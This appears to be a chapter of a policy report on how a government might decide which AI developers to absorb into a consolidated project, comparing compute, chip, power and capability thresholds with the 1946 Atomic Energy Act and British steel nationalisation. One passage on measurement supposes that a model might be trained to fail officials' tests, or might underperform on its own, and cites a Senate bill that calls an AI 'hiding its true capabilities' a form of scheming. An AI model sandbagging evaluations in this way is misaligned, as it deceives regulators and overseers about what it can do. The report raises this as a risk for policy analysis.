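A second rule covered much of what the first might miss. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country, whoever made it, and paid compensation for it. It could distribute material for research and medicine, and was supposed to distribute enough for widespread independent work, but nobody could receive enough for a weapon. Sixty days after the Act took effect, possessing fissionable material without permission became a crime. Two laboratories that each stayed under the production limit could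 not lawfully pool what they made, because the commission owned it. Raw uranium and thorium stayed in private ownership, but anyone who moved more than trivial quantities once they were mined needed a licence.

The Act named no companies and hardly needed to, because the government had paid for the huge plants of the wartime bomb project. The commission took over those plants on 1 January 1947, according to a history of the commission held by ICAAD. Companies could still operate them under contract, with reporting duties and frequent inspections.

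The boundary included commercial power reactors, which Congress later wanted outside it. A power reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so a company selling nuclear electricity would have been running a production facility. In 1954 Congress allowed private reactors under licence. A 1964 law, in a note reproduced by CustomsMobile, provides that private ownership of nuclear material does not reduce the government's power to regulate it. Within 18 years the United States had gone from owning the material to licensing private owners.

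### How far the comparison with AI holds

Steel was a very easy industry for a government to measure, because the product is heavy, the works can't move, and production usually changes slowly. Yet if Hobson was right, 25 of the 28 possible dates would have produced a different list. An AI developer can go from nothing to a very large training run within months, so a test based on last year's output would miss the developers that had grown fastest.

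The steel ministers could also be careless about the limit, because a steelmaker wrongly left out went on making steel, and at worst the corporation had an unwanted competitor. Strauss could call his own figure arbitrary without alarming anybody. Wrongly leaving out an AI developer could defeat the whole consolidation, so atomic energy is the closer comparison for any project concerned with safety or the theft of model weights.

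The 1946 research exception is the part most worth borrowing. Its AI equivalent would let a laboratory keep chips that were useful for research, as long as it could not train a dangerous model with them in a reasonable time. In the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run on chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, a thousand chips running continuously would take a little over three years, and ten thousand would take about four months. The laboratory with a thousand chips would stay independent if "reasonable" meant one year, but the government would absorb it if "reasonable" meant five. The commission had the same discretion over reactors, but the amount of plutonium in a bomb was fairly stable. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, so an AI commission would have to keep revising its threshold, and a laboratory could cross it without buying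 more chips.

The second rule in the 1946 Act has no good counterpart for AI. The commission could own all the plutonium because there was very little of it and nobody could duplicate it. Chips are physical and officials can count them, but millions are already in private hands and people use them for many things other than training frontier models. Model weights are closer to plutonium in how dangerous they are, but anyone who has them can copy them in an afternoon. Copying also weakens the British answer to evasion. If a tribunal voided the sale of a steelworks, the works would still be where the seller left it. A tribunal could void a sale of weights just as easily, but the buyer might have kept a copy, perhaps in another country, and the seller might have one too.

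Congress in 1946 mostly confirmed a monopoly that the government already had, so it could draw a very wide boundary without taking much from anyone. Private companies own nearly everything that matters in AI, as they did in steel, so a wide boundary would involve many unwilling sellers.

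## Drawing the line by computing power

The 1946 Act exempted reactors that could not make a bomb's worth of material in a reasonable time. A compute test would apply similar reasoning to AI. The consolidation would take over any developer that trains a model with more than a set number of operations, or has enough chips to do so. Governments already use training compute to decide which models to regulate, so officials who had to draw a boundary quickly would probably start with that measure.

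### What makes compute attractive

Training compute is one of the few things anyone can know about a model before it exists, because a developer has to reserve chips well ahead and knows roughly how many operations it will run on them. The EU relies on this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets its threshold, or once they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Nobody can test what a model can do until it is at least partly trained, and by then a spy can steal it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives this as the main reason governments use compute as a stand-in for capability, which is what they care about.

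*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists several other advantages of using compute. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning anything about the model. Thresholds are also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its compute to stay under one will usually end up with a weaker model.

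They also point out that using more compute costs more, so a compute threshold spares small firms from rules they cannot afford to follow. That matters for a reporting duty, because richer companies can pay for more paperwork, but a company's wealth has little bearing on whether it makes sense to take it over.

### From chips to FLOP

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

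Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the developer actually gets, which is well below 100 per cent. Nvidia's H100, the 2023 chip used in the earlier examples, is the usual reference point. Its top speed is about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10^26 FLOP in that time would therefore need roughly 29,000 chips, and a run of 10^25 FLOP about 2,900.

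The number of chips and the time a run needs depend fairly heavily on utilisation. At 30 per cent, the 10^26 run needs about 39,000 chips, and at 50 per cent about 23,000. The previous section's laboratory with a thousand chips would need almost eight years for the run at 40 per cent, compared with a little over three at full speed.

Buying the 29,000 chips for a 10^26 run would cost about $1 billion at $35,000 per chip. That price comes from xAI's Colossus cluster, which had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion in March 2025. Renting the chips for 100 days would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, and renting enough for the 10^25 run would cost about $14 million. A start-up could pay for the smaller run out of a single good funding round.

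Compute therefore keeps most organisations out of record-breaking training runs, but not out of runs that broke records a few years ago. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. For the largest companies, a training run of 10^26 FLOP is now small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. All of them working on one run at 40 per cent utilisation would have reached 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours. xAI, the smallest of the five labs that Epoch AI measured, would have needed under five days.

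### The thresholds already in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which the European Commission (2025) describes as a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a developer above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing, based on the model's capabilities, that it does not present such a risk.

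President Biden's 2023 order required companies that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model to report the training run, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order also covered clusters of chips with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster could complete a 10^26 run in 29 days. Both rules lapsed with the order.

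California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Both reserve their heaviest duties for developers that also have large revenues. These duties are mostly to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents.

Lawmakers chose all these numbers to decide who must file reports and run tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to state the outcome they want before choosing them. Nobody has done that for a takeover, so borrowing 10^26 because it is already in law would repeat Strauss's mistake with his 20,000 tons of steel.

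### How many developers are above each threshold

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models released by about mid-2025 that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Twelve developers made them. Seven are American: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other five are based in China, France and Saudi Arabia, so an American consolidation could not take them over. Epoch AI was unsure whether another 22 models belong on the list.

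Inflection is on the list for models it trained in 2023 and early 2024. In March 2024, its founders and most of its staff joined Microsoft, which has no model on the list. A consolidation based on past training runs would therefore have taken over what was left of Inflection while its former researchers kept working at Microsoft.

The table also includes the much lower threshold of 10^23 that the EU uses to decide whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. The model count for that threshold comes from The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, which cites Epoch AI and mentions another 126 possible models.

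| Threshold | Where it applies | What crossing it leads to | Known models above it, mid-2025 | US developers of those models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU | Documentation and transparency duties | At least 201 | No count |
| 10^25 | EU | Testing, incident reports, security | 33 | 7 |
| 10^26 | 2023 US order (revoked), California, New York | Reports to government, published safety plans | 3 | 2 |

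The three models in the bottom row are xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for which Epoch AI gives a "speculative" figure of 1.5 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is estimated at 6.4 × 10^25. For several newer models from OpenAI and Google, Epoch AI gives no figure and judges only that they are above 10^25. On the public evidence of mid-2025, a boundary at 10^26 would have covered xAI and perhaps Anthropic, but not OpenAI or Google.

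Many of these figures are rough, because developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimated compute from a model's test scores when it had no better evidence. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, but the method put it above the threshold at 1.5 × 10^25. In a takeover, an error like that would mean absorbing a developer needlessly.

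Public knowledge has got worse since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. It also reported that the compute used for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run by mid-2026 would have been around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either developers stopped increasing their runs that quickly, or they stopped giving outsiders enough information to tell. There is some evidence that growth slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5, released in 2025, would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, but fell short. A government could settle the question by ordering companies to report their figures, as Biden's order did, but outsiders would have no good way to check the list it drew up.

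Forecasts suggest that any fixed threshold will soon cover far more developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. These counts exclude versions that differ only in post-training. The 10^25 list has nearly three models per developer, and seven of its twelve developers are American. If both ratios held, there would be about six American developers above 10^26 at the start of 2027 and about fifty by 2030. The 2030 figure is probably too high, since the big labs may account for a growing share of models, but a threshold that covers a handful of companies at first could easily cover dozens later.

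The EU already has this problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were about to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, despite requests from experts and EU governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

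One remedy is to tie the threshold to the largest training run at the time. Epoch AI also projected that only 11 notable models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, according to its central estimate. Under the mid-2025 estimates, with Grok 4 as the largest run, a one-tenth rule would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^25. That would have included xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, with Meta and Google as borderline cases, which is much closer to most people's idea of the frontier.

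A moving threshold suits a project meant to end a race, but not one meant to protect dangerous weights, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous after someone trains a larger one. Also, once the government project has the largest training run, each increase in its compute would raise the threshold and let private developers train larger models.

### What a count of training compute misses

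Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They had good reason in 2024, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. Post-training has since come to use far more. xAI described the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4, in which a model practises on problems that a computer can mark, as being on the scale of pre-training. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP on each stage, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, a 10^26 threshold would cover it only if officials counted both stages.

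California's law counts the computation used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and the EU's Act suggests counting these and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler thought this impractical, partly because so many downstream companies fine-tune the same model. Their objection is still serious for open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If that computation counts toward the total of anyone who downloads and adjusts the model, every hobbyist who does so is above 10^25. If it doesn't, a company can start from Meta's model and add a great deal of its own computation before anyone notices.

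Even a complete count of the compute used to train one model leaves out most of what a lab does with its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rival lab that ran thousands of experiments but put off a large final run would look small under a test based on one model's training compute, although it might be about to overtake the others.

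Test scores also depend on how much inference a model uses on each problem, which is why Epoch AI gave up estimating the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores. Chips are improving quickly at inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two developers with identical training runs could therefore have systems of very different ability if one had ten times as many chips to run its model on.

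A developer can also train a model by distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The new model needs much less compute to reach a given standard because someone else has already done most of the discovery. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, would take fewer than 1,500 H100s for 100 days. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This is a sensible fix, but it requires officials to find out where a developer's training data came from, and compute was an attractive measure partly because it avoided such inquiries.

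Better algorithms would also make a fixed threshold less effective. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2028. A developer could then match a model the government had seized two years earlier while staying under the threshold. Heim and Koessler think this change is gradual enough that regulators could keep up by lowering the threshold. But they also give reasons to raise it, such as evidence that models of a certain size are harmless, or falling prices that bring in many small developers. Regulators could not tell from a compute figure which of these reasons is stronger at any given time.

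Ranking models by compute also puts some in the wrong order. Transformer quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was later updated to 3.6, took 3.6 × 10^25. The one-tenth rule would have included GPT-4.5 but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both estimates are rough, so this is only an illustration, but coding is one of the abilities that matter most to a race in AI research.

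### Counting the chips a developer holds

A consolidation could instead draw the line by what a developer could train with the chips it has. This test is closer to the 1946 Act, and it avoids several of the problems above because it applies whether the chips are used for pre-training, reinforcement learning or experiments.

Legislators have already written similar rules for data centres, with thresholds based on electric power. New York lawmakers voted for a one-year moratorium on data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, S&P Global reported. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would require disclosures from data centres of 25 megawatts or more, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Thresholds in state bills to protect other electricity customers range from 10 megawatts in South Dakota to 150 in Alabama, MultiState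 found.

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. A 20-megawatt data centre could run about 14,000 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is five times the EU's threshold, and could reach 10^26 in about 200 days. The clusters covered by Biden's order were seven times as large.

The conversion from megawatts to computing power is approximate. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 work out at about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so 20 megawatts would supply about 18,000 H100 equivalents. Because chips keep improving, a fixed limit in megawatts allows more compute every year.

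A rule based on power would also bring in companies that don't train AI models. A bank, a video-streaming service or a bitcoin miner might run a 20-megawatt site without a single AI chip, and many data-centre owners lease space and power to other companies. Warner's bill would apply at 25 megawatts whether or not anyone used the building for AI, which is reasonable for a law about water and electricity but would be absurd for one that took over the owner. Even if it counted only AI data centres, the rule could cover a great many sites. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, enough for nearly 1,500 sites of 20 megawatts.

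Officials could limit the rule to buildings used for AI, but then they would have to define use. For its tax provisions, Warner's bill defines an AI data centre as one that has at least one graphics processor and uses at least 20 per cent of the facility for AI. King & Spalding point out that the bill does not say how to calculate the 20 per cent. The British government raised the same difficulty about companies "predominantly" in steel.

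Counting AI chips directly would be better, but officials would still have to decide whether a rented chip counts toward its owner or its renter. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. If officials went by ownership, they would take over Oracle, which mostly rents its chips to others, and miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which are at the top of almost everybody's list.

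Measuring the computing power each developer uses gives a much better answer. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for xAI. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, but a threshold of 100,000 would have included all five developers even at the bottom of their ranges. Officials would need the cloud companies' records of how much computing power they rent out and to whom.

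Counting the compute a company uses also has drawbacks. About half of OpenAI's compute goes to running models for customers (inference), and a company that ran other developers' open-weight models for enough users would cross the threshold even if none of its employees could train one. Excluding inference would fix that, but a developer could then switch its inference chips to training after officials had finished counting.

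Renting also makes some developers depend on others' data centres. SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a government that seized those buildings because xAI had too many chips would also take computing power away from two of xAI's competitors. That might be welcome if the aim was to end a race, but it would be a problem if the government wanted to keep either company running.

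Any threshold set at a fixed number of chips would quickly go out of date. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A company with about 6,400 H100s in 2026 would pass 100,000 in 2029 just by growing its holdings as fast as the market.

### A first filter and a final decision

Heim and Koessler accept most of the objections to compute but conclude that regulators should use it only as an initial filter. A threshold should pick out models for closer scrutiny, and tests of what those models can do should then help regulators decide what their developers must do. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided the regulator could lift them if they proved unnecessary. The EU comes close to this. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer whose model the Commission has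 designated can ask for a reassessment after six months and, if the Commission keeps the designation, again every six months.

Reviewing a takeover after six months would be too late, because the absorbed company's staff and customers might be gone by then. The decision therefore has to be final from the start, and Heim and Koessler's argument implies that compute is not a good enough basis for it.

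A government could still use compute to decide whom to examine. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would have had to examine seven American companies on the mid-2025 list, which is a few months' work for a competent team. Few of the errors in the list would matter much, because a developer wrongly included would lose only some time. But a developer wrongly left out would never be examined, so the threshold should be lower than the level at which anyone expects to take over a company, and it should cover post-training and distilled models even if the figures are poor. The government would also need to freeze transfers of weights, chips and staff during the examination, for the same reason that Strauss wanted his clause about leakage.

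The practical objection is that the examination might not produce a clear answer. Officials with inconclusive test results and a deadline would be tempted to absorb every company above the computing threshold. That threshold, meant to be a broad filter, would then in effect decide which companies were taken over.

A compute threshold would work better as a final rule if it applied to training runs instead of companies. A law could forbid anyone outside the project to train a model with more than a certain number of FLOP without permission, as Forethought's draft treaty does at 10^27. Officials would not have to judge whether a company was dangerous or guess what it might do with its chips. If the limit proved too low, it could be raised the following year, and no one would have lost a company. OpenAI could stay private if it kept its training runs below the limit, but the compute it used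 for reinforcement learning would have to count towards the total.

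## Drawing the line by what models can do

The amount of compute a developer used would matter to a government only as a sign of what the developer's models can do. A capability test would measure that directly. The government would take over any developer whose models could do, or nearly do, something the government wanted to keep in one place.

A government could go further and set limits on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, say that a failure that prevents an aircraft from landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such limits promising for AI and would use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds. But because estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, they recommend that companies base their decisions mainly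 on capabilities for now. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and they indicate it better than compute does. Outsiders can also repeat a capability test, whereas checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's hardware, as Bommasani and colleagues point out.

A law could set an absolute threshold, covering any developer whose model has a named dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. This suits a project meant to protect weights from theft. A project meant to end a race would do better with a relative threshold, covering any developer whose best model scores within a set distance of the leader's. A forecast threshold would cover any developer able to reach a given level within, say, a year, whether or not it has tried.

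### A named dangerous ability

Developers already set absolute thresholds for their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models as High or Critical in several areas. In the 2025 version, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if, roughly, it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach that level. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named it OpenAI's first Critical model. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group.

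Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It has for some time treated its strongest models as though they had crossed CB-1. In its June 2026 system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

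Under these findings, a law that took over every developer with a Critical or CB-2 model would have included OpenAI and left out Anthropic. That difference would have had little to do with which company's models were more dangerous, because each company writes its own categories, and an ability that crosses a line at one may not cross any line at another. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find serious software vulnerabilities by itself. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 such vulnerabilities in June, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

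It is hard to tell from the evidence whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold. In November Anthropic again judged that the threshold had not been crossed, this time by Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on two tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model a poor judge of which ideas were new.

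thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. In a company's own safety policy that gap is tolerable. In a takeover law, it would mean that a company could not tell what it had to stay below, and a court would have little to check the decision against.

Anthropic and the critic thezvi disagreed outright about a threshold for autonomy, which concerns how much a model speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. Days earlier METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. thezvi thought this left Anthropic no basis for confidence. But METR's figure was for a newer internal model, and he was relying on his own view that the two models are fairly close. No takeover was at stake in this disagreement.

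Developers currently do most of the measuring of what their models can do, and they make all the decisions. The British government's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But the developer chooses which version of a model to give outside testers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, which led to widespread "null compliance".

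A takeover law would give companies a much stronger reason to decide that it didn't apply to them. OpenAI called Astra Critical when the consequence was a restricted release. If the consequence had been losing the company, its managers would have had a strong reason to read the evidence differently or to stop running the tests that produced it. The government would therefore have to run the tests itself, with staff at least as good at testing as the labs' own.

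It would also have to decide how specific to make the threshold. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a required testing protocol, with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe. Specific rules are more certain and easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. For safety regulation, the paper recommends starting with principles under close supervision, since the risks are poorly understood. That works for a duty a company can gradually learn to meet, but a principle such as "absorb any developer whose models are too dangerous" would leave the choice of companies to whoever held office, much as Britain's 2026 steel law did.

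A threshold at human-level general ability would be particularly easy to dispute. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets that definition. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and found that none met the standard expected of an employee. Both judgements are reasonable, so a minister and a company's lawyer could each cite the one that supported their case.

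### A set distance from the best model

In 2023 the British government defined frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models". A year later it dropped "today's". Koessler and colleagues note that this change makes the frontier move as models improve.

To apply a relative test, officials need a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single number for each model. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

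Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 3.5 points equals about three months of progress, 7 points about six months, and 14 points about a year. The table applies these gaps to the scores as of 1 September 2026, when Anthropic led.

| Developer | Best scored model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind | Within 3.5 points | Within 7 points | Within 14 points |
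|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 | In | In | In |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | In | In | In |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | Out | In | In |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 | Out | In | In |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | Out | Out | In |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 | 10.6 | Out | Out | In |
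| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 19.4 | 16.6 | Out | Out | Out |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 131.0 | 31.4 | 27 | Out | Out | Out |
| Amazon | Nova Pro | 123.9 | 38.6 | 33 | Out | Out | Out |

The index includes no Microsoft or Amazon models newer than December 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what either company could build now. A few smaller American developers, whose last scored models are also old, would rank below Amazon.

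The conversion into months matches past scores fairly well. The best score passed Google's 157.1 in March, about five months before Google released its model.

A boundary three months behind the leader would include two companies, one at six months would include four, and one at a year would include six. Meta missed the six-month line of 155.5 by 0.3 of a point, but Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for its score runs from 153.4 to 157.8, so Meta could belong on either side. The interval for the leader's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8. A line 7 points below the bottom of that interval would include Google, xAI and Meta, while a line 7 points below the top would exclude all three.

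The law would also have to say what the distance is measured from. By 1 September Fable 5 was almost three months old, and the trend in the best score had risen to about 165.2. Measured from the trend, the six-month line would have included only Anthropic and OpenAI, and Thinking Machines would have fallen just outside the one-year line. The law would need to specify whether foreign models count, too. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.3, ahead of Google, xAI and Meta. If the law measured from the best model anywhere, a foreign company's release could one day determine which American companies the government took over.

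Leaders also change often. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, but no model since has led for much longer than three months, according to Epoch AI. Since September, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models. The website Globaia, which republishes the index, now lists a best score of 174. It lists GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in Epoch AI's September table, so the two sets of figures may not be on quite the same scale. If they are, a best score of 174 would put the one-year line at 160, above the September scores of Google, xAI and Meta. Those companies would stay outside the consolidation until they released something better.

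After a consolidation, the leader would presumably be the government's own project. The line would rise whenever that project pulled ahead, as a moving compute threshold would. If the project paused, outside developers would narrow the gap and cross the line, and the government would have to take over more of them because it had been cautious.

### What can go wrong with the measurement

These scores describe models that already exist. Bommasani and colleagues define a quantity's determination time as the moment officials can first know it, which for a model's abilities comes only after development. The developer learns what the model can do before anyone else, and could copy the weights or move them abroad before reporting the result. Officials could test unfinished versions during training, but that would require inspectors inside the lab with access to the weights.

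A public index also leaves out models that developers have not released publicly. In early May 2026, Anthropic's highest-scoring model on the index was Claude Opus 4.7, at 155.9, almost 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7. A three-month line would therefore have left Anthropic out. Yet Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and partners in its Project Glasswing programme were already using that model to find and fix software bugs. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and took first place. It claimed that Fable 5 surpassed anything it had "ever made generally available", which leaves open whether it had a stronger model that was not generally available.

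A law would have to cover unreleased models and say which form of a model to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from performing some tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise. Those scores are appropriate for customers, who will use the model that way, but they are the wrong measure for a government worried about theft, because a thief with the weights could probably remove the safeguards or run the model without them.

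Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the index, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer, scored 161.7, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress. Better tools, better instructions or some extra training can raise a score further. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, teams reported serious practical problems that Anthropic thought might come from the product and its tools rather than the model. Passing a test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but failing one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

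Developers today want high scores because they attract customers. Under a takeover law, a developer near the line would have reason to lower its score by submitting an early version of its model, allowing the model little computation, or training it to fail the kinds of question that officials ask. Such training might be hard to detect. The model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. This possibility worries some members of Congress, and a Senate bill, discussed below, lists an AI system "hiding its true capabilities" as a form of scheming.

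Finally, tests stop separating the best models once those models all score close to full marks, which Epoch AI says tends to happen within one to three years. Combining many benchmarks into an index delays the problem, but somebody still has to keep writing harder ones. METR, which measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time, has a similar problem. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Mythos Preview had already reached that range. If Congress had set its threshold at a 40-hour task, nobody could have said which developers had crossed it.

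### Able to get there within a year

Even a perfect test of every existing model would miss developers that were about to catch up. At the start of 2026, Meta's highest-scoring model, Llama 4 Maverick, was at 133.0, while the leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, was at 155.1. Meta was 22 points, or about 19 months, behind, which put it outside all the lines in the table. On 8 April it released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6, only 6 points, or about five months, behind the leading model at that time. Meta's lab already had substantial computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to about a million H100 chips.

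A forecast threshold is meant to include a company in Meta's position. It resembles the test in the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which was based on what a facility could produce rather than what it had produced.

Developers improve at different rates. Meta gained almost 20 points in the year to April 2026, whereas xAI gained about 9 in the 13 months between Grok 4 and Grok 4.6. The simplest forecast instead assumes that every developer improves at the average rate. A developer 14 points behind would then match today's leading score in a year, and the list would be the same as the one-year column of the table. Thinking Machines had no model on the index until July 2026, so a forecast made before then would have had to rely on its staff and its money.

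Officials could instead use developers' chip counts to forecast what they will be able to train. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model the government fears took 10^27 FLOP to train and that better algorithms will halve the requirement within a year. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so a developer would need about 40,000 of them running for a year. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all use far more than that. Microsoft and Amazon own far more, although their scores leave them outside every line in the table.

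If learning from a stronger model's answers cut the requirement by another factor of ten, 4,000 chips would be enough. Renting those for a year would cost about $70 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, and the list would then include many start-ups. The forecast has in effect become a compute test plus two guesses, one about algorithms and one about whether the developer's researchers know how to use the chips. Physicists in 1946 could calculate a reactor's plutonium output much more reliably than anyone can make either guess.

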